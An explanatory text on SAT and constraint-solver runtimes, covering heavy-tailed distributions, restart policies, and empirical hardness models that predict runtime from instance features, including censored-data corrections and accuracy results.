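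Every real solver has a finite mean runtime, because a formula with $n$ variables has a finite search tree. The power law therefore can't continue indefinitely, and Gomes and colleagues describe their distributions as truncated. If the tree in the example allows at most $n$ misses, the mean is $3 \times 1.2^n - 2$, which is about 27,000 for $n = 50$ and 250 million for $n = 100$. The median is 2 in both cases. Experimenters usually have to set a cutoff far below the time needed to search the whole tree, so in practice the infinite-mean model describes the data well.

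Jia and Moore (2004), in *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?*, proved that mistakes that take a long search to undo occur in a natural problem, colouring the nodes of a random graph with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. When the average number of edges per node is between 1 and about 3.85, their two backtracking algorithms have a fair chance of succeeding without backtracking, yet the expected number of backtracks grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

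The proof relies on cases where early choices leave three mutually connected nodes with only red and green available, which makes the colouring impossible to complete. The algorithm does not identify this triangle as the cause, so it keeps recolouring other nodes and failing at the same triangle until it has backtracked to those early choices. Jia and Moore also found experimental evidence, but no proof, that the probability of exactly $b$ backtracks falls roughly as $1/b$ up to some limit, which would make a run of thousands of backtracks about as likely as a run of millions.

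### When heavy tails appear and vanish

Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, looked for the boundary between the two kinds of behaviour. They generated random problems in which each variable takes one of several values and the constraints forbid certain pairs of values. For each setting they used more than 20 solvable instances, ran a randomised solver at least 10,000 times on each, and let every run finish.

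One series of instances, with 17 variables and 8 values per variable, varied the proportion of forbidden pairs from 5 to 24 percent. The runtime distributions had heavy tails up to about 9 percent. Above that, the runs were long but similar in length, and the tails decayed exponentially. Some of the longest runs on the loosely constrained instances exceeded the longest runs on the tightly constrained ones. The likely reason is the constraint gap that Gent and Walsh described, which makes a bad guess slow to undo.

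The same study measured how deep the solver searched in subtrees that contained no solution. On one heavy-tailed instance, the probability of reaching depth $N$ fell as $e^{-0.408N}$, and the effort of searching to that depth grew as $4.832^N$. The imbalanced tree model with $p = e^{-0.408}$ and $b = 4.832$ predicts $\alpha = 0.408/\ln 4.832 = 0.26$, close to the 0.27 measured from the runtimes. On a second instance, the predicted value was 0.439 and the measured value was 0.443. In the region without heavy tails, the depths did not follow an exponential distribution.

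Better search methods make the tail lighter on a given kind of problem. Bessière, Fernández and colleagues (2003), in *Pareto-like Distributions in Random Binary CSP*, compared methods on problems with 20 variables and 10 values. With 7.5 percent of pairs forbidden, plain backtracking had an $\alpha$ of 0.32 when it chose variables at random and 0.45 when it took the most constrained variables first. With 12 percent forbidden, a solver that also looked one step ahead had an $\alpha$ of 0.59, which a better rule for choosing variables raised to 0.92. However, stronger methods also showed heavy tails on more tightly constrained problems, where weaker methods were uniformly slow.

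Unlike Satz and Relsat, the randomised local search solver Walksat did not have heavy-tailed runtimes on the logistics instance. Its runtimes on such instances are closer to an exponential distribution, under which restarting does not help because the chance of success in the next thousand flips is the same however long the solver has been running.

In 2021 Jan-Hendrik Lorenz and Florian Wörz found an exception in solvers that add randomly chosen clauses before starting local search. The original formula implies these clauses, so they leave its solutions unchanged, but they can make it much faster or slower to solve. Over many random choices of added clauses, the runtime closely followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the runtime follows a bell curve. This distribution is long-tailed, meaning that a run that has already lasted very long will almost certainly last any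 given amount longer. It is not heavy-tailed by the definition above, because its mean and variance are finite. Lorenz and Wörz proved that, under mild conditions, restarts reduce the expected runtime for every long-tailed distribution. Here, restarting means drawing a new set of clauses.

### Restarts

If the solver has probably made a bad choice early on, restarting it with new random choices is often better than waiting. On the school timetable, each run has a 20 percent chance of being unfinished after 1,000 backtracks. If the solver restarts every 1,000 backtracks, the chance that all of the first ten runs fail is about $0.2^{10}$, or one in ten million, and those runs use 10,000 backtracks in total. A single run without restarts has a 5 percent chance of being unfinished after one million backtracks.

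The same reasoning removes any heavy tail. If every run stops after $c$ backtracks and the runs are independent, the total number of backtracks $S$ satisfies

$$P(S > s) \le P(X > c)^{\lfloor s/c \rfloor}.$$

This bound shrinks exponentially in $s$ as long as a run has some chance of finishing within the cutoff. The expected total is

$$E[S] = \frac{E[\min(X, c)]}{P(X \le c)}.$$

In the imbalanced tree with $p = 0.6$ and $b = 2$, the expected work is infinite without restarts. Restarting after each unit of work reduces it to $1/0.4 = 2.5$ units.

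The choice of cutoff matters a great deal. Gomes and colleagues measured its effect with randomised Satz on the logistics problem:

| Cutoff in backtracks | Runs that succeed | Mean total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With the best of these cutoffs, 16, more than 99 percent of the runs fail. Raising the cutoff to 250 makes each failed run almost 16 times as long but only doubles the success rate. With a good cutoff, the randomised solver took 95 seconds on average, against 108 minutes for the original deterministic one. On a circuit-design problem, the time fell from over 24 hours to 165 seconds. On a block-stacking planning problem that showed no sign of a heavy tail, restarts only reduced the time from 30 minutes to 23.

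Restarts can also exploit unusually short runs. On the logistics problem, 70 percent of runs take more than 100,000 backtracks, but about 2 percent finish within 200. Gomes and colleagues conjectured that the short runs might also follow a power law on very hard instances. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) reports such "left heavy tails" in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, with a neural network guiding the search. They were most common among puzzles that a specialised solver had failed to solve in two hours.

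The explanation given there is that nearly all the moves are easy for the network, but a few critical ones are not, and a mistake at any of these leads into an enormous dead end. Suppose a puzzle of size $n$ has $\log_2 n$ critical moves and the network gets each right with probability one half. It gets them all right with probability $1/n$, so a single run nearly always fails on a large puzzle, but about $n$ short runs are enough on average. In the experiments, splitting the search into several runs helped only when the total number of explored positions was large enough. Two runs began to beat one at around 2,000 positions, and five began to beat two at around 5,000.

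Finding the best cutoff requires knowing the distribution, which one rarely does for a new instance. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved that a fixed cutoff is optimal when the distribution is known, and gave a universal sequence of run lengths for when it is not:

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$$

Whenever two runs of the same length have finished, the next run is twice as long. The 15 runs shown include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets the same total time. The sequence always includes a length within a factor of two of the best cutoff, but because we don't know which length that is, we also spend time on the others. If the best fixed cutoff has expected time $\ell$, the universal sequence has expected time at most proportional to $\ell \log \ell$. No other sequence chosen without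 knowledge of the distribution can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

Despite this guarantee, Gomes and colleagues found that in practice the sequence often reached useful lengths too slowly. They also found that good cutoffs tend to be similar across instances from the same domain, so cutoffs based on earlier instances can do better. *Dynamic Restart Policies* (2002), by Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, presents rules for using observations of the current run to update the estimated runtime distribution and decide whether to restart.

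### Unsatisfiable formulas and clause learning

Restarts help less when a formula has no solution. A lucky sequence of guesses can end the search almost at once on a satisfiable formula, but on an unsatisfiable one the solver must refute both values of every variable it branches on. A good branching order can shorten the whole proof, but no run can be shorter than the shortest proof available to the solver. If that proof needs 5,000 backtracks and the solver starts from scratch after every 1,000, it will never finish. To remain complete, a solver has to keep raising its cutoff, as Gomes and Walsh note.

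Clause-learning solvers lose less when they restart, because they discard their current guesses but keep the clauses they have learned, which are part of the proof. These clauses also change the formula, so even a deterministic solver will search differently after restarting. Ryvchin and Strichman therefore consider the original heavy-tail argument relevant only to solvers with some randomness. Restarts in clause-learning solvers need a further explanation.

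Theoretical work has found that the benefit of restarts depends on the details of the solver. *Complexity-Theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT Solvers* considers idealised solvers that always make the best choices their rules allow. If such a clause-learning solver must fix the order of its variables and their values in advance, restarts shorten its proofs by at most a polynomial factor. For plain backtracking, restarts add no power as long as the solver can choose its next variable freely. *Learning-Sensitive Backdoors with Restarts* shows that when a clause-learning solver cannot jump back over several guesses at once, the backdoor it has to find can be exponentially smaller with restarts than without.

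Restarts have long been standard in SAT solvers, so a modern solver's runtime is usually the total over many short searches. A model fitted to one restart policy may be wrong for another, even if nothing else in the solver changes.

### Predicting the whole distribution

Most empirical hardness models use regression to predict a single number, usually the logarithm of the runtime, which reduces the effect of extreme values. In the imbalanced tree with $p = 0.6$ and $b = 2$, the mean runtime is infinite, but the base-2 logarithm of the runtime has a mean of 1.5. Given enough data, a regression model would therefore predict $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8 units of work. That is reasonable for a typical run, but it doesn't show that about one run in 165 takes at least 1,024 units.

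A second instance on which every run takes exactly 3 units would get almost the same prediction. Restarting after one unit of work is ideal for the first instance, but with that policy the solver would never finish the second. Someone deciding how much time to set aside also needs to know the chance that a run will exceed that time, which depends on the spread of runtimes as well as the typical value.

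In their 2000 paper, Gomes and colleagues wanted a way to predict heavy tails on a new instance without running the solver on it many times. A model that predicts the runtime distribution from instance features would do this. In 2018, Katharina Eggensperger, Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter introduced DistNet, a neural network of this kind. The user chooses a family of distributions, and the network takes an instance's features and outputs the parameters of one distribution in that family. For the lognormal family, these are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the mean and standard deviation of the log runtime.

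Training adjusts the network to make the observed runtimes as probable as possible. For a run that took time $t$, the lognormal version minimises

$$\frac{(\ln t - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma,$$

leaving out terms that do not depend on the network. If $\sigma$ were the same for every instance, this would amount to ordinary regression on log runtime. Because the network predicts $\sigma$ as well, it can report that one instance has much more variable runtimes than another. Claiming a small spread is costly when the runs turn out to be far from $\mu$, and the second term penalises claiming a large spread everywhere.

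Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter tested the method on five algorithms for SAT and planning. It predicted the runtime distributions of new instances better than earlier methods, which had learned each distribution parameter separately, and it needed only a few runs per training instance to do so. In 2021 Jake Tuero and Michael Buro extended it to Bayes DistNet, which also represents uncertainty about the network's weights. Bayes DistNet did better than the original when training data were scarce. It can also learn from censored runs, which were stopped at a cutoff, by training the network to assign high probability to runtimes above that cutoff.

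The choice of distribution family limits what such a model can predict about very long runs. The lognormal distribution that best fits the imbalanced tree above has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.9 in base-2 logarithms. Under this distribution, the chance of a run of at least 1,024 units is about six in a million, but the true chance is six in a thousand. More data would not correct this, because no lognormal distribution has a power-law tail. Modelers also cannot detect the error from the data beyond the longest cutoff used in training, because every run that got that far is recorded only as unfinished.

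## How a hardness model is built

Building an empirical hardness model takes five steps:

1. Choose a solver, fix its settings, and collect instances like those it will face.
2. Compute the features of every instance.
3. Run the solver on every instance, up to a cutoff, and record the runtimes.
4. Fit a function from the features to the logarithm of the runtime.
5. For a new instance, compute the features and evaluate the function.

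The third step takes most of the computer time. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012), Hutter, Xu and colleagues fitted most of their models in seconds, but a single solver run could last up to an hour.

### Collecting the instances and runtimes

A model learns how features relate to runtime in one collection of instances, and the relation may not hold elsewhere. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) built models for a program that chooses a solver for each formula. They wanted the program to win solver competitions, so they used 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions: 2,300 random, 1,490 handmade and 1,021 industrial. They ran seven solvers on each formula with a cutoff of 1,200 seconds. They used 40 percent of the formulas for fitting and 30 percent for tuning, and set aside the remaining 30 percent for the final test.

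The researchers dropped about a third of the formulas before fitting any models because none of the seven solvers solved them. Their training data, like that for Li and colleagues' model of MapleSAT, therefore lacked the formulas for which a warning would be most useful. If only some of the solvers failed on a formula, the researchers kept it and recorded a censored run for each solver that failed.

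### Why the model predicts a logarithm

Most fitting methods minimise the sum of the squared errors. If the errors are in seconds, predicting 3,300 seconds for a 3,000-second run adds 90,000 to the sum, while predicting 100 seconds for a one-second run adds 9,801. The fit would therefore mostly reduce errors on the longest runs. In base-10 logarithms, the two errors are 0.04 and 2, so the second adds over 2,000 times as much to the sum as the first.

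The logarithm also turns exponential growth into a straight line. The runtime on random formulas at the satisfiability threshold doubles with roughly every 20 extra variables, so its base-10 logarithm rises by about 0.015 per variable, a linear trend that a weighted sum of features can represent directly.

The drawback, as with the imbalanced tree in the previous section, is that the prediction reflects a typical runtime and not the average.

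### The 138 features

A useful feature has to be related to runtime and cheap to compute. People who know the problem design the features by hand, although later graph neural networks take the formula's graph as input instead. Hutter and colleagues first simplify each formula with a standard program, SATElite, and then compute most of their 138 features from the result:

| Group | Features | What they measure |
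|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 | Variables and clauses, before and after simplification |
| Graph structure | 29 | How variables and clauses are connected |
| Balance | 13 | Mix of negated and unnegated variables; share of very short clauses |
| Closeness to Horn form | 6 | Clauses with at most one unnegated variable |
| Backtracking probes | 7 | Forced values, depth of contradictions, estimated tree size |
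| Linear programming | 6 | Solution when variables may take fractional values |
| Local search probes | 22 | Progress of two local search solvers in two seconds each |
| Clause-learning probes | 18 | Number and length of clauses learned in two seconds |
| Survey propagation | 18 | Estimated freedom of each variable |
| Computation time | 12 | Seconds spent on computing the other features |

There are so many features because most measurements produce a list, with one number per variable or per clause. A model needs the same number of inputs for every formula, so the researchers summarise each list with several statistics, such as its mean, minimum, maximum and entropy (a measure of how varied the values are).

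The graph features come from three graphs. The first connects each variable to the clauses that contain it, the second connects variables that share a clause, and the third connects clauses. The features include the number of edges at each node and the distances between nodes.

A formula with only Horn clauses is easy because unit propagation alone decides it. The Horn features measure how close a formula is to being all Horn, although a few non-Horn clauses can make it hard.

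The linear programming features come from an easier version of the problem, in which a variable can take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Each clause becomes an inequality, so "$a$ or not-$b$" becomes $a + (1-b) \ge 1$. Linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time. The features record how many variables equal 0 or 1 in the solution and how far the others are from those values.

Survey propagation, an approximate method from statistical physics, estimates the probability that a variable is true in every solution, false in every solution, or free to take either value. Features based on these probabilities therefore estimate something close to the size of the backbone. Finding the exact size would take at least as much work as solving the formula.

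Probing features come from running a solver briefly. Like Leyton-Brown and colleagues, Hutter and colleagues report that local search probes often help to predict the runtime of tree search. The time features are the times taken to compute the other feature groups, so they need no extra computation. For instance, a linear program that takes a long time to solve may indicate a large or awkward formula.

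Computing the features can take a long time. On the industrial formulas in the same study, the full set took 231 seconds on average and about 6,000 seconds at worst, longer than the solvers' one-hour cutoff. The features that the researchers class as quick to compute took 24 seconds on average. For SATzilla, where time spent on features counts against the program, Xu and colleagues used only 48 features and stopped computing them after 60 seconds.

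### Three features by hand

The four-clause formula from the first section has three variables, so its ratio of clauses to variables is $4/3$, or about 1.33.

The balance features compare how many variables in a clause are negated and how many are not. The original papers call this a ratio, but Provan-Bessell, Dalla and colleagues (2022), in *SATfeatPy*, found that SATzilla's code computes a bias:

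$$2 \times \left| 0.5 - \frac{\text{pos}}{\text{pos} + \text{neg}} \right|.$$

Here "pos" is the number of unnegated variables in the clause and "neg" is the number of negated ones. The bias is 0 if the two numbers are equal and 1 if either is zero.

| Clause | Unnegated | Negated | Bias | Horn clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |
| not-$a$ or $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| not-$b$ or $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
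| not-$a$ or not-$c$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The mean bias is 0.5, and the fraction of Horn clauses is 0.75. Adding the fifth clause, "not-$b$ or not-$c$", makes the formula unsatisfiable but changes these numbers only modestly. The ratio rises to 1.67, the mean bias to 0.6 and the Horn fraction to 0.8. The linear program doesn't distinguish the two formulas either, because setting every variable to one half satisfies the original four inequalities and the fifth.

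### Estimating the size of a search tree

One of the backtracking probes uses a method that Donald Knuth devised in 1962 and analysed in *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs* (Knuth, 1975). It estimates the size of a whole search tree from a single random path. Starting at the root, one counts the available branches, picks one at random, counts the branches there, and continues until the path ends. If $d_k$ is the number of branches at level $k$ and $c_k$ the cost of processing the node there, the estimated cost of the full search is

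$$C = c_0 + d_0 c_1 + d_0 d_1 c_2 + d_0 d_1 d_2 c_3 + \cdots$$

The method treats the path as typical. If the root has three branches, it assumes the other two lead to subtrees like the one it entered.

Knuth's example is Instant Insanity, a puzzle in which the player lines up four coloured cubes so that each of the four long sides of the row shows four different colours. Allowing for symmetry, there are 3 ways to place the first cube, 16 for each of the next two and 24 for the last. A search that abandons a line-up as soon as a colour repeats on any side examines 524 placements in total.

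Suppose a random path picks one of the 3 placements of the first cube, finds that 4 of the 16 placements of the second are compatible, picks one of those, and then finds that none of the 16 placements of the third works. Its estimate is

$$3 + 3 \times 16 + 3 \times 4 \times 16 = 243.$$

Other paths give estimates of up to 1,107. Weighted by their probabilities, the estimates average exactly 524. The average is correct for every tree because a path reaches a given node at level $k$ with probability $1/(d_0 d_1 \cdots d_{k-1})$, and the formula multiplies the work done at that node by the inverse of this probability.

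A single estimate can be far from the true tree size even when the estimates are correct on average. For a binary tree in which every node counts as one unit, a path of length $d$ gives the estimate $2^{d+1} - 1$. Kilby, Slaney and colleagues, in *Estimating Search Tree Size*, consider a tall, thin tree in which one of the two branches at every level is a dead end. With 20 levels, this tree has 41 nodes. Half of all random paths stop at the first level and give an estimate of 3, while about one in 524,000 reaches the bottom and gives an estimate of more than two million. Each doubling of the estimate halves its probability, so the estimates follow a power law with $\alpha = 1$ up to the depth of the tree. Their average settles as slowly as the average runtimes in the previous section.

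Search tree size is also hard to estimate for many SAT solvers. They choose the next variable according to the contradictions they have met, so the tree doesn't exist until the solver has searched it. Kilby and colleagues note that one can make random choices instead, but the estimate then describes a mixture of trees and is no longer correct on average for the solver's own tree. The estimate can still be a useful feature, because the regression learns how it relates to runtime and can correct a consistent bias. Hutter and colleagues found the estimate very useful for predicting how long complete solvers take on unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas.

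### Ridge regression

The simplest common method predicts the log runtime as a weighted sum of features. Xu and colleagues prepare the features in three stages:

1. They start with no features and repeatedly add the one that most reduces the error on instances left out of the fitting.
2. They add the products of all pairs of the chosen features, including each feature's square.
3. They repeat the selection on this larger set.

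Products of features let the model represent effects that a weighted sum of the features alone cannot. With only the ratio of clauses to variables, predicted runtime can only rise or fall steadily as the ratio increases. Adding the square of the ratio lets it rise to a peak and fall again, as runtime does around a ratio of 4.26. Adding the product of the ratio and the number of variables lets size matter more at some ratios than at others.

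Selecting features first keeps the number of products manageable. Hutter and colleagues keep 30 features, form their 465 pairwise products and squares, and then select 20 terms. With 100 features and a million runs, there would be over five billion products and squares to compute.

Let $\Phi$ be the table of selected terms, with one row for each instance, and let $y$ be the list of log runtimes. Ridge regression chooses the weights

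$$w = (\delta I + \Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\delta$ is a small constant, 0.001 in SATzilla. These weights minimise the sum of the squared errors plus $\delta$ times the sum of the squared weights. To predict the log runtime of a new instance, one multiplies each of its terms by the corresponding weight and adds up the results.

The constant $\delta$ is there because many features nearly duplicate one another. Suppose two features are identical, and that

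$$\Phi^\top\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 100 \\ 100 & 100 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Phi^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 50 \\ 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without $\delta$ the matrix has no inverse, because only the sum of the two weights matters. Weights of 0.25 and 0.25 fit the data as well as 1,000,000.25 and −999,999.75. With the second pair, a tiny difference between the two features in a new instance would produce an absurd prediction. Adding $\delta$ gives the first pair, to within about a millionth.

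Even with this safeguard, the model can make a wildly wrong prediction for an instance with unusual feature values, because products of those values grow quickly outside the range of the training data. On a very mixed set of optimisation problems, Hutter and colleagues found a few ridge regression predictions that were wrong by enormous factors.

### Random forests

A regression tree avoids such predictions by dividing the instances into groups using yes-or-no tests on their features, such as whether the ratio of clauses to variables is at most 4.1. For a new instance, it predicts the average log runtime of the training instances in the same group. To build the tree, a program tries every feature and threshold and picks the split that gives the smallest sum of squared deviations from the two group averages. It then splits each group in the same way.

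A single tree can change drastically when a few training instances change. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each built with some random choices. Hutter and colleagues use ten trees and consider a random half of the features at each split. They also place each threshold at random between the two neighbouring values in the data, so that the forest's predictions change more gradually than a single tree's.

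Their version predicts a variance as well as a mean. Each group at the end of tree $b$ stores the mean $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$ of its log runtimes. For a forest of $B$ trees,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mu_b, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \mu_b^2\right) - \mu^2.$$

Suppose a forest has two trees, which predict log runtimes of 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.04. The forest's mean is 2.5 and its variance is $(4.04 + 9.04)/2 - 6.25 = 0.29$. The spread within the groups contributes 0.04, and the difference between the trees' predictions contributes 0.25. A large variance may therefore mean that similar instances have very different runtimes, or that the training data contain few similar instances.

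Random forests gave the best predictions on all the SAT collections in the study. The researchers credit this to trees handling different regions of the data separately, so that random formulas, for example, need not affect predictions for industrial ones. But like the model of MapleSAT, a forest can't predict a runtime longer than any in its training data.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts from similarity. A function called a kernel measures how alike two instances are, typically as

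$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\sum_l \lambda_l (x_{i,l} - x_{j,l})^2\right),$$

where $x_{i,l}$ is feature $l$ of instance $i$, and fitting sets the constants $\lambda_l$, which determine how much each feature counts. The predicted log runtime is a weighted combination of those in the training data, with weights that depend on these similarities. The method also gives a variance, which grows as the new instance becomes less like any in the training data.

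Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so Hutter and colleagues used an approximation that compares instances with a random sample of 300 from the training data. The approximation did about as well as random forests on uniform collections of instances and worse on mixed ones.

### Mixing predictions for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas

The relation between features and runtime differs between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. In earlier work, Eugene Nudelman and colleagues found that models trained on only one kind were simpler and more accurate. But nobody knows which kind a new formula is until a solver has solved it.

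The hierarchical model of Xu and colleagues guesses. It has three parts:

1. A classifier uses the features $x$ to estimate the probability $s$ that the formula is satisfiable.
2. Two ridge regressions, one trained only on satisfiable formulas and one only on unsatisfiable ones, each predict the log runtime.
3. A weighting function uses $x$ and $s$ to decide how much each prediction should count.

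If $q$ is the weight of the satisfiable model, the combined prediction and the weight are

$$\hat{y} = q\,\hat{y}_{\text{sat}} + (1-q)\,\hat{y}_{\text{unsat}}, \qquad q = \frac{e^{v^\top [x;\,s]}}{1 + e^{v^\top [x;\,s]}}.$$

Here $[x; s]$ is the list of features with $s$ appended, and fitting chooses the numbers $v$ to minimise the squared error of $\hat{y}$. The weight can differ from $s$ because the model trained on satisfiable formulas sometimes gives the better prediction for an unsatisfiable one. Using only the model for the more likely answer could produce a large error when that answer is wrong.

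For example, suppose the satisfiable model predicts 10 seconds, the unsatisfiable model predicts 1,000 seconds, and $q$ is 0.8. The combined base-10 logarithm of the runtime is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$, which corresponds to about 25 seconds, a runtime that is unlikely under either model. The two predictions and their weights are more useful for planning how long to wait, because they show a substantial chance that the run will take around 1,000 seconds.

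How well this works depends on how accurately the classifier predicts satisfiability. Provan-Bessell and colleagues tested classifiers on 3,000 artificial formulas, half of them satisfiable. A random forest was right 91 percent of the time using 38 features that took 0.03 seconds to compute. Adding probing features, which took about 3 seconds, raised its accuracy to 99 percent. The formulas came from only ten families, so part of this accuracy may come from recognising the family. The classifier also doesn't prove its answer, so it can guide a runtime prediction but cannot replace the solver.

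### Correcting for censored runs

If researchers leave censored runs out of the training data, or record them as if they had finished at the cutoff, the model underestimates the runtime of hard instances.

Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate lifespans from data that include people who are still alive. Xu and colleagues use a method that Josef Schmee and Gerald Hahn published in 1979:

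1. Fit a model with every censored run recorded at the cutoff.
2. For each censored run, take the model's predicted distribution of log runtime, discard the part below the cutoff, and compute the mean of the rest.
3. Replace the recorded value with this mean and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

If the predicted distribution is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\kappa$ is the logarithm of the cutoff, the new value is

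$$\mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1 - \Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\kappa - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$.

Suppose the model predicts a base-10 log runtime of 3.2, or about 1,585 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the solver was stopped at 1,200 seconds. Then:

- The logarithm of the cutoff is 3.079, so $z = (3.079 - 3.2)/0.5 = -0.24$.
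- $\varphi(z)$ is 0.387 and $1 - \Phi(z)$ is 0.596, and their ratio is 0.65.
- The new value is $3.2 + 0.5 \times 0.65 = 3.525$, or about 3,350 seconds.

The run's imputed runtime is more than twice the original prediction, because the cutoff has ruled out the fastest 40 percent of the distribution. If the model had predicted only 100 seconds with the same standard deviation, the imputed runtime would be about 1,800 seconds. In both cases the next fit predicts higher runtimes for similar instances, which raises the imputed values in the following round.

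These values depend on the assumed shape of the distribution beyond the cutoff, where there are no data. If runtimes above 1,200 seconds followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.47$, the exponent measured from backtrack counts on the order-11 quasigroup problem, the mean log runtime of the stopped runs would correspond to about 10,000 seconds. The method would then still underestimate the runtimes of hard instances.

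Random forests need a change to the method, because if every tree receives the same value for a censored run, the trees make similar predictions for it and the predicted variance is too small. *Bayesian Optimization With Censored Response Data* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2013) gives different trees different values, spread over the part of the distribution above the cutoff. If the run in the example appeared three times in the forest's data, its values would be about 1,850, 2,900 and 5,300 seconds.

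Hutter and colleagues tested these treatments by applying artificially low cutoffs to runs whose true times they mostly knew. With the same cutoff for every run, leaving out the censored runs led to consistent underestimates. Treating the cutoff as their runtime gave good predictions below the cutoff but not above it. Schmee and Hahn's method and the modified version gave unbiased predictions up to about twice the cutoff, which is a small extension when runtimes vary by factors of thousands. Using different cutoffs for different instances gave much better predictions of long runtimes.

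### Updating the estimate during the run

Features computed in advance are the same for every run on an instance, so they can't distinguish a lucky run from an unlucky one. Observing the solver can provide that information, but only after the search has begun.

Kilby and colleagues estimate the size of a binary search tree from the branches the solver has already completed. A branch of length $d$ gets the weight $2^{-d}$, which is the probability that a random path would follow it, and the estimate is

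$$\frac{\sum_d 2^{-d}\,(2^{d+1} - 1)}{\sum_d 2^{-d}},$$

where the sums run over all completed branches. Suppose the solver has finished three branches, of lengths 3, 3 and 2. Their weights add up to one half, so it has covered half the tree in this sense, and the estimate is $5.5/0.5 = 11$ nodes. The explored half contains 5 nodes besides the root, and the method in effect assumes that the other half is the same size.

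The researchers checked how much of the search was complete when such estimates implied that it was half done. On unsatisfiable random formulas, the average was 50 percent. On a pigeonhole formula, only 12 percent was complete, because the part searched first was a poor guide to the rest.

This estimate assumes that the solver backtracks one step at a time through a fixed tree, which clause-learning solvers do not do. *Online Estimation of SAT Solving Runtime* (Haim and Walsh, 2009) therefore adapts the estimate to handle jumps and uses its logarithm as one feature in a ridge regression. The regression predicts the logarithm of the number of contradictions the solver will reach before it finishes. Its other features include the depth of the search and the lengths of the jumps and learned clauses. Nearly all of them take constant time to update, so measuring them hardly slows the solver.

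The start of each search is noisy, so Haim and Walsh wait before measuring. In their tests with the solver MiniSat, each restart allowed a search 1.5 times as long as the one before. For a search of $s$ steps, they skipped the first 500 steps or 2 percent of $s$, then observed for 1,000 steps or 1 percent of $s$, using the larger number in each case. The model then made a prediction, which was also used as a feature for the predictions after later restarts and improved them slightly.

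The tests covered random formulas and formulas from software and hardware verification. With restarts switched off, predictions were less accurate for satisfiable formulas than for unsatisfiable ones, because a solver stops as soon as it finds a solution, however much of the search tree is left.

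## How accurate the predictions are and where they fail

The most extensive test of these models is the evaluation Hutter and colleagues published in 2014. They ran 11 solvers with default settings on collections of SAT, optimisation and travelling salesman instances. This gave 35 solver-collection pairs, which the paper counts as 35 instance distributions. They stopped any run that reached one hour and recorded its runtime as one hour.

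The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation to test the models on unseen instances. They divided the instances at random into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, predicted the runtimes in the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set once.

### Measuring the error

The main measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the logarithm of the runtime:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \mu_i)^2}.$$

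Here $y_i$ is the base-10 logarithm of the true runtime on instance $i$ and $\mu_i$ is the predicted logarithm. An error of 1 means the prediction was ten times too high or too low. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If three predictions are wrong by factors of 2, 2 and 100, the RMSE is 1.18, which corresponds to a factor of 15.

A random forest predicted the runtime of the solver Minisat on 7,012 mixed formulas from SAT competitions with an RMSE of 0.47 in $\log_{10}$ runtime. Its predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about three ($10^{0.47} \approx 3$), while the runtimes spanned almost six orders of magnitude.

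An RMSE is easier to judge when compared with the standard deviation of the log runtimes, which is the RMSE of a model that always predicts the average. *Online Appendix for AIJ Article “Algorithm Runtime Prediction”* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2013) gives these standard deviations, along with rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if the model puts the instances in the right order of difficulty and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one.

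| Solver and instances | Standard deviation | Forest's RMSE | Typical factor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, woodpecker conservation | 0.73 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Minisat, software verification | 0.9 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Minisat, mixed competition formulas | 1.8 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.90 |
| CryptoMinisat, industrial formulas | 1.8 | 0.72 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Gurobi, mixed optimisation problems | 1.6 | 1.17 | 15 | 0.64 |
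| lp_solve, mixed optimisation problems | 1.1 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.60 |

The forest accounts for about 93 percent of the variance in Minisat's log runtimes on the mixed formulas, but only about half the variance in Gurobi's on the mixed optimisation problems.

The very low errors at the top of the table come from uniform collections. The woodpecker instances, which concern buying land to protect an endangered bird, came from a generator that produced 20 instances for each of 99 combinations of map and budget. With a random split into ten parts, nearly every test instance has the same map and budget as some of the training instances. The software verification formulas all came from five programs. These results show that a model can predict runtimes for more instances like those it was trained on, but not whether it can do so for a new map or program.

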